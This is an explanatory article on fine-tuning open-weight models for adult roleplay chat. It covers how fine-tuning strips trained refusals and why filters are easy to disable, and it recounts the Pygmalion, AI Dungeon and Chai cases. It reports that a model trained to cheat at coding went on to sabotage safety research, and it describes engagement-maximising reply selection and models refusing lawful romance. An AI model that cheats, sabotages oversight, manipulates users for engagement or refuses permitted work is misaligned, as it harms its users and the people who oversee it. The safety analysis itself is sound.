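# Fine-tuning open-weight language models for adult roleplay chat, and the safety issues it raises

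## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and roleplay chat

Roleplay chat is interactive fiction that a person writes with a language model, a program that generates text. The person writes one part in a scene, and the model writes another character's replies. For many adults, the scenes are romantic or sexual. Companion services, the websites and apps that offer continuing conversations with AI characters, have tens of millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment to which over 100 independent experts contributed.

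Some adult roleplay chat runs on open-weight models, which are language models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Hobbyists and small companies fine-tune these models by training them further on the kind of conversation they want, then run them on their own machines or offer them through a website. This gives adults fiction that many general-purpose chatbots have declined to write. The same steps can also remove the original developer's safeguards, putting children, people depicted without their consent, and the users themselves at risk.

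### From weights to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers (Barolo, 2026), a model given the words "The study found that" might assign a probability of 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats these steps until the model produces a token that marks the end. Because the draw is random, the same message can lead to different replies.

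The probabilities come from the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network influence one another. What a model can write and what it usually declines to write both depend on these numbers, and the weights file contains no explicit rules about sex or politeness. Anyone who can change the numbers can therefore change either.

Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, they run the model over trillions of tokens, much of it text from the public web, and adjust the weights whenever it predicts the next token badly. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands or more specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, since web pages contain both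 patterns.

Supervised fine-tuning makes the base model more useful by training it further on example conversations with good answers, which it learns to imitate. Preference tuning then uses the judgements of people who compare two or more replies to the same message and pick the best. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, describes two ways of using those judgements. Developers can train a reward model, a second model that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them, and then adjust the language model's weights to favour high-scoring replies. Or they can train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

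Both stages take far less computation than pre-training. Türkoğlu reports that for InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, supervised fine-tuning of the largest models took 4.9 units of computation and preference tuning took 60, against 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3, the model it was built on. Those are roughly 0.1% and 1.6% of the pre-training computation, and they leave out the cost of paying people to write and rank answers. Fine-tuning can also work with less data. In another experiment that Türkoğlu describes, 9,000 conversation examples produced better results on chatbot tests than 450,000 examples from a public collection of instructions. A hobbyist who could not afford pre-training can start from published weights and pay only for fine-tuning.

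The quality of preference tuning also depends on the preferences used. About 40 people, most of them English speakers, supplied the judgements for InstructGPT. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that models trained on human approval sometimes pander to the user. A company could also train on signals other than approval, such as whether a reply keeps people in the chat.

A model trained to answer questions can play a lighthouse keeper or a lover after little extra training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory that would explain why. To predict the text of novels, interviews and forum arguments, a model has to learn to simulate many kinds of people. Later training brings out and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. On this view, an assistant's ordinary reply is already a sort of roleplay, and a roleplay model differs mainly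 in which character it has learned to produce and how readily it switches characters.

*The persona selection model*, Anthropic's shorter account of the theory, reports that training its model Claude to cheat on coding tasks also made it misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. The wider change did not appear when the training text explicitly asked for the cheating. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play. Whether fiction gives the same protection to a roleplay model trained on villains is an empirical question. Anthropic is not certain how completely the theory explains model behaviour, or whether it will hold for models with much more intensive later training.

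### A character card at work

In roleplay, the character is usually described to the model in text. A character card is a file that describes a persona and a scene, and the model processes it before the chat begins. Card formats vary but overlap considerably. The template in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) covers background, speaking style, personality and the character's relationship with the player. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which uses a pool of 300 cards to evaluate roleplay, adds an opening, a current scene and example dialogue.

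Suppose a card describes Ansel, the keeper of a lighthouse on a northern island. He is sixty, speaks in short sentences and distrusts visitors. He has heard no news from the mainland since the last supply boat. The scene is a storm at night, and the card opens with Ansel looking up at a knock on the door. The user writes that her boat's engine has failed and asks to come in.

The chat software joins the card, the conversation so far and a marker showing that Ansel speaks next into one document, which the model continues one token at a time. After so much text about storms and surliness, the model is far more likely to have Ansel complain about her wet boots and let her in than to offer help with a spreadsheet. The model keeps no memory between replies, so when she answers, the software sends the whole document again with the new messages at the end. In *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of roleplay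 in simulated story worlds, the software also includes a character's card word for word in every prompt for that character.

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, a maximum that Barolo calls the context window. Barolo also notes that material in the middle of a long text often gets less attention than material at either end. A story that runs for months will outgrow the window, so the software has to drop or condense something. Ansel can stay gruff because his card is included every time, but details the visitor gave in the first week may be lost.

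None of this changes the weights, and the same card works with many different models. A card for a sexual scene goes through the same steps, but some models have learned to decline such scenes. A model that has may drop the Ansel character mid-conversation and politely explain that it cannot continue. Fine-tuning is one way to prevent this. The trainer supplies conversations in which the character stays in the scene, and the model learns to imitate them. The same training run can therefore improve dialogue and reduce refusals, whether or not the trainer wanted both.

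### Which safeguards travel with the weights

Developers can add safeguards at several points, starting before the model is trained. They can filter the training data so that the model never learns from certain material. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say that blocking websites with a lot of adult or toxic content is common practice, though there is no shared standard for it. Developers can then use demonstrations and preference judgements to train the model to refuse certain requests. The *International AI Safety Report* describes both kinds of safeguard as "baked into the model parameters".

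The remaining protections surround the model. System instructions are text that a service adds to the conversation to set the model's role and limits. They reach the model in the same way as a character card, so they work only as well as the model follows them. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator on four companion services, gives an example. One of the four, Nomi, said it had added a hidden instruction to each of its characters to reject encouragement of self-harm and child sexual exploitation and abuse material, or CSEA material. (eSafety did not run technical tests of what the services told it.)

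Input and output filters are separate programs that check what the user writes and what the model answers, so they don't rely on the model's own compliance. Chai, another of the services, reported that when its filter flagged a user's message, a different model replied that the message was inappropriate. The *International AI Safety Report* rates filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

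Age assurance, meaning any method of verifying, estimating or inferring a user's age, controls who can reach the chat. Finally, moderators review flagged conversations, users report what they have seen, and staff pass unlawful material to the authorities. Companies based in the United States must by law report child sexual abuse material they find on their services to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

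Fine-tuning and self-hosting weaken safety in different ways. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Self-hosting means running the model on one's own or a rented computer, which removes the service provider.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Effect of further fine-tuning | Effect of self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Weights | Holds better for whole fields of knowledge than for tone or willingness | None |
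| Trained refusals | Weights | Can weaken or disappear, even by accident | None, while the weights stay as they were |
| System instructions | Service | The text remains, but the model may follow it differently | The user writes, edits or omits them |
| Input and output filters | Service | None | Absent unless the user installs them |
| Age assurance | Service | None | Absent |
| Human moderation and reporting | Service | None | No provider to review chats or receive reports |

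Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but nobody can make users install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Identity checks, content restrictions and oversight of use all depend on the developer controlling users' access to the model, and releasing the weights gives up that control. They conclude that, of the protections a developer can add to a finished model, only safety training still applies after release.

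Safety training often does not last long. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid it, and training on ordinary, harmless datasets unintentionally weakened it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier explanation of why fine-tuning is so easily reversed: it rarely alters what a model is capable of, and typically adds only a thin "wrapper". If that is right, a model that declines to write a sex scene may still have most of what it needs to write one, and a few more rounds of training would restore the ability.

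Filtering the training data looks more durable, because a user cannot restore what the model never learned, but its strength depends on the subject. According to Casper and colleagues, removing whole fields of science or engineering gives durable protection, whereas removing toxic text, or trying to shape whether a model refuses harmful requests, does not. Erotic fiction is probably closer to the second group, because it requires little specialist knowledge and a modest set of stories can supply the vocabulary. Users can also get around filtering without any training. Tse and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use information supplied during the conversation, and a character card is part of that conversation.

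People can get an altered model without any of these skills, because one trainer can weaken the refusals and upload the result for others to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of such text models. These are a type of community fine-tuned model, meaning a model that members of an open platform have altered and shared for reuse. Other users publish compressed copies that run on ordinary computers but are somewhat less accurate. A hosting platform can take a file down, and the *International AI Safety Report* considers this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but copies on private drives remain. The original developer cannot recall them or make anyone install a correction.

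Releasing a model's weights openly has benefits. Researchers can inspect the model, speakers of small languages can adapt it, and people can keep sensitive text on their own devices instead of sending it to a company. This privacy is particularly useful for sexual conversations.

Altering a model's weights and running it without a provider remove different safeguards, and one can happen without the other. Someone who self-hosts an unaltered model keeps its trained refusals but loses a provider's filters and age checks. If a company builds a website on a community fine-tuned model, the refusals may be gone, but the company can still filter messages, check ages and employ moderators. The regulator eSafety expects this of companies. It says a service using other people's models may not know what went into their training, but can still filter prompts and check outputs, and is responsible for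 doing so. Both kinds of safeguard are lost only when someone self-hosts an altered model, which leaves almost no protection.

### What "uncensored" covers

Hobbyists call a model uncensored when somebody has deliberately weakened or removed its trained refusals. The word does not describe what people use the model to write, and in practice it does not distinguish between three kinds of content that call for different safeguards.

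Much of the demand is for sexual fiction about invented adult characters, read by adults in countries where it is legal. Refusals to write this fiction enforce the developer's policy. The developer may have sound commercial reasons for that policy, and users may reasonably want a different product. Removing these refusals does not remove any safeguard that the law requires for adult readers.

Under Australia's rules, under-18s should not be able to access pornography, including "high-impact text-based sexual content", even where adults may lawfully read it. The rules treat material encouraging self-harm or suicide similarly. A filter that checks only the text cannot enforce this distinction, because the same text can be lawful for an adult and restricted for a child. Training a model to refuse such requests protects children but also blocks adults. Age assurance addresses the reader's age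 directly, but a self-hosted model has none.

Some material is unlawful whatever the reader's age. In Australia, child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) material includes text as well as images and video, and covers what AI systems generate. Whether purely written fiction counts depends on the country. Prevention has to rely on the training data, refusals, filters and people who report offences. Even careful filtering of the training data leaves a risk. eSafety warns that a model trained on adult pornography and innocent images of children may be able to produce abuse material even if its training data contained none. A service that removes refusals to allow lawful adult fiction therefore needs another barrier against this material, and someone who runs the model at home would have to add one voluntarily.

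The legal categories are less clear-cut than this division. Australian classification places CSEA material in class 1, self-harm material in class 2, and pornography in either class, depending on what it depicts.

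## Pygmalion: a user community trains its own roleplay model

Roleplayers had an early clash with their model's supplier, OpenAI, in 2021 over AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the Utah startup Latitude. Players typed what their character did or said, and the model wrote what happened next. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), the game launched in December 2019 on a model OpenAI had released openly. In July 2020 Latitude moved to the more capable GPT-3, which OpenAI sold only as a service. The stories got better, and OpenAI could now monitor them and set conditions. OpenAI made most customers use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but at first it exempted Latitude.

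Many players used that freedom for sex scenes. One player found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game, downloaded several hundred thousand stories and searched a sample of 188,000. Of these, 31% contained words suggesting explicit content.

In spring 2021 OpenAI's new monitoring system showed that some players were prompting AI Dungeon to write sexual scenes involving children, and OpenAI demanded immediate action. Latitude later wrote in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it could either adopt OpenAI's filters, which would have blocked sex and fantasy violence altogether, or build its own in a very short time. It built its own and switched on a test version without telling players, on 26 April according to Utah Business.

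The filter worked badly. Wired reported that a mention of an "8-year-old laptop" could set off a warning. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, a player who wrote as a mother said the game would not let her character hug her children goodbye. Latitude's software banned some people by mistake, and its staff read private stories that the filter had flagged. If a flag looked correct, staff might also read that player's other stories.

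Some players had not written the offending passages themselves. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on stories it had not screened properly, and community members found unsafe material in them. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data. This account comes from Latitude, which was explaining its own failure, but it fits Wired's report that players had complained since the game's first months that the AI wrote children into sexual scenes.

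A leak soon supported the privacy complaint. On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 fragments of players' stories on the forum 4chan. In AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, Latitude traced the fragments to a contractor who was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. Latitude said it had not known that OpenAI had passed on the stories.

Latitude stopped reading players' stories in August. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) also describes a new arrangement with OpenAI, under which the game would send text that triggered OpenAI's filter to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking it. Those models were slower, but only Latitude's rules applied to them. AI Dungeon now generates several replies and shows one that passes its filter, and no moderator reads unpublished stories.

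### A model from the users of Character.AI

Character.AI is a companion service where users write characters for themselves and others to chat with. It opened as a test website in September 2022, according to Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture. In January 2023 the company told users on Reddit that pornographic content "will not be supported at any point in the future", though it was working on villains who don't always have to be polite. PiunikaWeb (2023) reported that a petition for an optional adult setting passed 20,000 signatures within three months. Some early users were already looking at less restricted services.

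By then a group of roleplay enthusiasts called PygmalionAI was building its own model. *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) dates the start of the group's data collection to December 2022, a month before Character.AI's statement. It says the group lacked good dialogue data and wanted conversational models that anyone could use. The paper does not mention the filter, so its role in the project's origins is inferred from the timing and from what users did elsewhere. 404 Media later reported that many people frustrated by the guardrails on Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT made their own chatbots on sites built around open models, although those sites required more technical skill.

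An early result was PygmalionAI's *Pygmalion 6B*, whose file history goes back to at least 11 January 2023. The group fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model by the research collective EleutherAI, on 56 megabytes of dialogue, some of it partly machine-written. It used four graphics processors for the training. The group called the model a proof of concept and warned that it was unsuitable for minors because it would sometimes produce X-rated text.

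Pygmalion was built on GPT-J, a base model with no trained refusals to remove, so it was not an uncensored model in the strict sense. Character.AI's restrictions applied only to its own service and did not affect people who ran Pygmalion themselves. Meta's Llama models, which followed in 2023, gave later projects and companies a stronger base model.

### From chat log to training example

PIPPA, short for Personal Interaction Pairs between People and AI, is the public part of the data the community gathered for its models. Volunteers ran a browser script that copied their Character.AI conversations and the characters' descriptions to a central server. The published dataset has 1,049,015 messages in 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters.

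Each record holds a character's name and description, the greeting that opens every conversation, and the messages that follow. Some also have a longer definition with sample dialogue. One record that Gosling and Dale print is a survival game. Its greeting describes the player as hungry in the snow, with a backpack and a knife, near a campsite where smoke is rising.

To turn such a log into supervised training examples, a trainer starts with the description, then adds the greeting and the conversation up to a message from the player. The next reply in the log is the target, and training makes its tokens more likely after that text. The next example adds that reply and the player's next message to the history, and its target is the reply that follows. A ten-message conversation yields about four examples. Trainers also replace the placeholders that stand for users' names, because otherwise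 the model would learn to write them.

From many examples, the model learns to use the description at the top of the text as a guide to how the character talks, and to reply in that voice at roughly the length of the replies in the examples. PygmalionAI advised users to lay out their own chats in the same order, with the persona before the dialogue, because the model performed best that way.

This procedure doesn't label replies as good or bad, so the model learns to imitate dull replies as closely as witty ones. Because Character.AI's model wrote the replies in the logs, Pygmalion was partly learning to copy a commercial competitor's model, including its habits.

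Conversation length also varies widely in the logs. The median is 10 turns, but a few very long conversations, the longest with 11,491 turns, raise the mean to 40. Multiplying the mean by the number of conversations gives almost exactly the number of messages, so a turn here is a single message. Half the conversations therefore have at most ten messages, including the greeting, and together they contain no more than about an eighth of all messages. Training on every message thus mostly teaches the model how the keenest users chat. The most common character categories are anime, fantasy and action, which Gosling and Dale attribute to the tastes of the community that supplied the logs.

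### Who agreed to the use of the logs

According to Gosling and Dale, PIPPA contains only logs that users explicitly allowed the project to publish. They also describe the choice as a chance to opt out, which is a weaker standard because silence can then count as agreement. The choice covered only publication, so contributors who kept their logs out of the public dataset had still sent them to a project that existed to train models.

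The group searched the public logs for personal details and removed or altered what it found, but admitted that some might remain. It did not check the logs exhaustively, and Gosling and Dale acknowledge that unsuitable material may have got through. A model can repeat unsafe passages from its fine-tuning data to people who never asked for them, as Latitude's experience shows. Gosling and Dale also describe no age check for PIPPA's anonymous contributors, so they had no evident way of knowing whether all of them were adults.

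Permission from the person chatting does not cover everyone whose writing is in the log. PIPPA averages about 21 conversations per character, and the people who created the characters were often not the ones who submitted the chats. The dataset includes the creators' descriptions and sample dialogues, and Gosling and Dale mention no attempt to ask their permission. The creators had offered their characters for strangers to talk to, but that does not mean they agreed to have their writing included in a file that anyone can download and train on.

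Character.AI's model wrote more than half of the text, since it produced roughly every other message and usually the longer ones. Gosling and Dale report no agreement with the company. Later changes to the company's website stopped the script from working, whether or not that was the purpose. Character.AI could complain that a rival had learned from a product it paid to develop, but that commercial grievance seems less serious than the exposure of a private person's sexual writing, which nobody can undo once others have copied the file.

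### Stories taken without asking

PIPPA's contributors sent in their own chats, but other collections take writing from people who do not know about it. In April 2025, someone using the name nyuuzyou published a dataset copied from Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit library of fan fiction. Nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* lists about 12.6 million works, each with its full text, the author's username and a content rating, which could be "Explicit". The page recorded 2,244 downloads in one month, but not how many people trained a model on the stories.

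Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou* gives the fullest account, but it isn't neutral, as its title suggests. The organisation behind AO3 also runs Fanlore. Nyuuzyou had copied material from seven platforms, including Character Hub, a library of character cards. By 23 April, all the datasets on the hosting platform Hugging Face had been deleted or suspended because of takedown notices under US copyright law. Nyuuzyou contested the notices and uploaded the data to a Chinese platform, which removed it within hours, and to a personal website in Russia, where it stayed up.

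One defender argued that AO3 had no right to demand the removal of its users' stories because it does not own them, but conceded that individual writers could send removal notices. The same person argued that training on the stories was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. Another defender said the protest hurt only people building on the work of large AI companies, which were not open about their own data practices, and compared it to attacking a local clinic out of anger at the drug industry. A writer on the other side replied that fan fiction is unpaid work done out of love, and that its author alone decides where it goes.

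Large companies probably trained on fan fiction. *AO3 vs AI*, from UBC's Allard School of Law, recounts how a writing tool built on GPT-3 could use the vocabulary of the "Omegaverse", a genre of erotic fan fiction with terms that hardly appear anywhere else. But a company's earlier copying doesn't mean the writers gave permission, and publishing their stories as a dataset, with usernames attached, spreads them further.

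The Organization for Transformative Works, AO3's parent body, had already set out its position in 2023 in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*. It said that in December 2022 it had asked Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use, to stop copying the site, but that it could not remove stories from existing datasets. It wanted writers to have a right to opt out of AI training, though one commenter insisted that only opting in would count as consent. It also suggested that writers limit their stories to registered users, which would have protected them from nyuuzyou, who copied only public stories.

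The same problem is more personal on roleplay forums because two people usually write the scenes for each other. Another dataset on Hugging Face contains 290,544 forum posts for training one-to-one roleplay models. Its card describes the posts as "scraped by a third party" and mentions no permission from the people who wrote them.

### The case for adult roleplay

Adults who want these models often give privacy as their first reason. One man told Vice that AI Dungeon had let him explore sexual interests his wife did not share, without being unfaithful to her. Another player, a survivor of childhood sexual assault, used it to work through those experiences in scenes that could be paused or edited. These accounts do not establish a therapeutic benefit, but they show why people do not want others reading their private fiction. The leak of May 2021 showed that the risk of exposure was real. When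 users host a model themselves, no moderator or contractor sees the text.

Players also defend the game as a way of writing. One, who goes by Mimi, claimed to have written more than a million words with AI Dungeon, including poetry, parodies of *The Twilight Zone* and erotic adventures. Mimi accepted that Latitude should police what people published, but not what they kept to themselves. A Character.AI user told 404 Media that a filter is boring for people who like dark stories.

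A 19-year-old quoted in Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends* thought it fair for OpenAI to keep sexual content from minors, but unfair to ban paying adults. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, adopted much the same view in October 2025, when he promised that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for users who had verified their age (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*).

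These arguments are persuasive for lawful fiction about invented adults, but they do not justify sexual material about minors or settle how real people should be treated when users write them into a scene. Semafor also found that some permissive services were full of sexual characters designed to resemble underage girls.

*Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025) offers some evidence of how much lawful writing refusals block. Lai compared four commercial models in April and May 2025. The main test used 20 roleplay requests at four levels, from watching a sunset together to graphic sex. Lai scored each reply from 0, a complete refusal, to 4, a description of sexual activity.

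| Model | Response to the roleplay requests |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Refused all 20, including an innocent romantic date |
| GPT-4o | Wrote romance, and steered more explicit requests towards milder scenes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Took part at the two mildest levels, varied at the third and refused the fourth |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Inconsistent, sometimes promising to keep things respectful and then writing a sexual scene |

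Claude's response to one mildly suggestive request scored 0, GPT-4o's scored 1, and Gemini's and DeepSeek's both scored 4. Lai concludes that what users are allowed to write depends on which product they happen to use, and that romance writers and sex educators face unpredictable obstacles.

The evidence on romance is clear enough, at least for Claude as it was then, but the evidence on education is thin. Lai also asked eight informational questions about sexuality, but the results section reports no refusals of them. The scoring has problems too. Lai cites DeepSeek's answer to one request as an example of explicit engagement but elsewhere scores it 1, meaning a polite refusal. With five requests per level, a few doubtful scores could change the results, and a second run might have produced different replies.

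All four models are now old, but the restrictions on ChatGPT remain. Altman had promised the adult mode for December 2025. OpenAI then moved it to the first quarter of 2026 and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026), delayed it again in March to work on other features. In September, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests. Character.AI still didn't allow NSFW content in January 2026, according to Android Authority's *Does Character.ai allow NSFW content?* (2026), which told readers who wanted unfiltered chats to look elsewhere.

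## Chai: training chatbots on what keeps users talking

PygmalionAI's training method included no signal to separate good replies from dull ones. Chai Research, the company behind the companion service Chai, took such a signal from its users' behaviour, counting a reply as a success if the user kept talking after it. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* how they trained a reward model on signals of this kind and tested it on the live app.

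The chatbot in these tests was a version of GPT-J, the open-weight base model that PygmalionAI also used. Irvine and colleagues say only that it was fine-tuned on "novels and literature", which they preferred because ordinary conversation data made the replies bland. According to the model's Hugging Face page, *Lit-6B*, the training text was 2 gigabytes of light novels, erotica and annotated literature. The chatbot had therefore learned from erotic writing before Chai measured which replies its users liked.

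### Three labels and a scorer

OpenAI paid people to compare replies when training InstructGPT. Irvine and colleagues considered this slow and expensive, and thought annotators might struggle to judge how engaging a reply is. They instead used 50 million partial conversations from Chai, each with a record of what the user did next. Each partial conversation ends with a chatbot reply, so a conversation with ten replies appears ten times. The team also anonymised and published the conversations. The paper doesn't mention asking the people who wrote them for permission, as was also the case with PIPPA's character creators.

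The user's behaviour gives each reply a label, y, which is 1 for a good reply and 0 for a bad one. The team tried three versions:

- The user kept talking. The label is 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply. With K set to 1, only the last reply in a conversation gets a 0. Setting K to 2 worked better, and higher values did not help.
- The user did not ask for another reply. Chai has a button that discards a reply and generates a new one. The label is 0 if the user pressed it.
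- The user gave a high rating. Chai asks for a rating of one to four stars on about 5% of replies. The label is 1 if the rating reached a chosen number of stars.

The reward model learns to predict the label from the text. Its formula is

$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i,\, u_{1:i},\, r_{1:i-1})$$

Here r_i is the chatbot's i-th reply, u_{1:i} is all the user's messages so far, and r_{1:i-1} is the chatbot's earlier replies. The vertical bar means "given". If the label is whether the user kept talking, a reward of 0.8 is a prediction that 80% of users would keep talking after this reply in this conversation. Most of the scorers were versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The smallest has 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the chatbot.

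Chai then used the scorer in a method called best-of-N selection. The chatbot writes N replies to the same message, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the winner:

$$r_i = \underset{r \in S}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; R(r)$$

S is the set of N candidates, and "arg max" means the candidate with the highest reward. Chai normally used four candidates. If they score 0.61, 0.74, 0.58 and 0.70, the user sees only the second.

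Selecting replies this way can almost eliminate a type of reply from what users see, even if the chatbot still generates it often. Suppose half of the sampled replies set some limit, such as when the character says it is late and suggests stopping for the night, and the scorer always ranks those replies lowest. The user then sees one only when all four candidates set a limit, which happens 0.5^4 = 6.25% of the time. With eight candidates, it would happen about 0.4% of the time.

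This calculation illustrates the incentive and is not a finding of the paper. Irvine and colleagues did not count replies that set limits, and a real scorer would rank them less consistently. But the first label does create this incentive, because a reply in which a character suggests stopping gets a 0 if the user agrees and leaves.

### What the live tests found

Irvine and colleagues tested their scorers in two steps. First they randomly assigned new and existing users to groups that used the chatbot with or without a scorer. They followed each group for at least twelve hours, longer if it had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions, and compared the average number of messages users sent per conversation. If a scorer beat the previous best, they tested it again on groups of at least 10,000 new users and measured retention, the share of users who were active on the thirtieth day after their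 first conversation.

The paper's summary reports that conversations were up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%, both compared with the same chatbot without a scorer. The retention figure comes from a test of three scorers, each trained on a different label.

| What the scorer predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
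| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The scorer that lengthened conversations most raised retention by 12%, the smallest gain of the three. That is well below the other two, even allowing for margins of about 4.5 percentage points on each result. The gap between the second and third scorers could be due to chance. The data don't show why avoiding unwanted replies would matter so much for retention, but one bad reply may be enough to put a new user off the app.

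The 70% figure is harder to trace because it appears only in the summary. The highest result in the body of the paper is 54%, and part of that came from replacing Chai's chatbot with Pygmalion, which made conversations 16% longer without a scorer. Elsewhere the team reports a gain of about 50% with four candidates, and a further 13.6% from raising the number to sixteen. These gains compound to 70%, but the paper describes no test of that combination, and some of its results are left blank and marked "X". The scorer with the best retention lengthened conversations by 17%, so the two headline figures do not describe the same system.

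Both figures are also relative. The paper doesn't give the underlying rates, but if 10 in every 100 new users had been active on day 30 without the scorer, about 13 would have been with it. For a company with millions of users, that is a large gain, and it required no change to the chatbot's weights.

Star ratings were much less useful. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, which leaves little to learn from. A scorer that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect, but one that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars made conversations about 9% longer.

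Adding training data helped more than enlarging the scorer: ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters added 5. This favours companies that already have a large audience, though Chai published its dataset, which gave smaller developers a way to train similar scorers. Generating extra candidate replies also helped, but each one takes computing power and may keep the user waiting. When the team delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

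The tests don't show whether the scorer drew the most absorbed users in further, because the team left out every conversation longer than 100 messages. On 25 October 2022, Chai recorded 531,044 conversations. Half had at most ten messages, but 1.2%, or more than 6,000, had over 500. A handful of conversations that long can skew an average, so excluding long conversations was a reasonable way to get a stable number.

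### Putting the preference into the weights

Best-of-N selection runs in the company's service and doesn't change the chatbot's weights. The company generates four replies for each one it delivers, and it can switch the scorer off at any time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains the same sort of preference into the weights.

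DPO needs pairs of replies to the same message, with a judgement of which is better. For example, a visitor asks Ansel, the lighthouse keeper from the character card described earlier, what is behind the locked door. In one reply, he glances at the key on its nail, mutters that it's only lamp oil and tells her to sit by the stove. In the other, he calls this a great question and lists five things people often store in lighthouses. Most roleplayers would prefer the first reply.

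The older method, which trains a reward model on such pairs and then tunes the chatbot to earn higher rewards, includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the best balance between reward and penalty has a known form:

$$P_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; /\; Z(x)$$

In words, the ideal tuned model, P_best, takes the original model's probability, P_0, for each reply y to the text x and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward r. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The equation also works backwards:

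$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log P_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) - \log P_0(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

So the reward for a reply can be read off from how much likelier the tuning has made it. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible reply, but it is the same for both replies in a pair. A standard model of choice, named after Bradley and Terry, holds that the chance of someone preferring one reply depends only on the difference between the two rewards. When one reward is subtracted from the other, Z(x) disappears. What remains for each reply is its log-ratio, which measures how far training has changed the reply's probability:

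$$g(y) = \log P_\theta(y \mid x) - \log P_0(y \mid x)$$

The two log-ratios give the loss for the pair. Training tries to make the average of this number, over all the pairs in the dataset, as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The text before the reply: here, the character card and the conversation so far |
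| y_w and y_l | The preferred ("winning") reply and the rejected ("losing") one |
| g(y) | The log-ratio of reply y: the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one |
| θ | The weights that training is changing |
| P_θ(y given x) | The probability that the model with those weights gives to reply y after text x |
| P_0(y given x) | The same probability from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage |
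| log | The natural logarithm |
| σ | The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |
| β | A positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference; a larger β keeps it closer |

At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss for the pair is −log 0.5, or about 0.693.

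Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for Ansel's gruff reply and −3 for the list. The gruff reply is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the list about a twentieth as likely. With β at 0.1, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss has fallen to −log 0.622, or 0.474.

That is still far from zero, although the model has changed a lot. If the two replies were equally likely at first, the preferred one is now about 148 times as likely as the other. With a small β, the model can move a long way from its starting point before the training updates become small. The updates from a pair do shrink as the model learns to rank it correctly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this adjustment.

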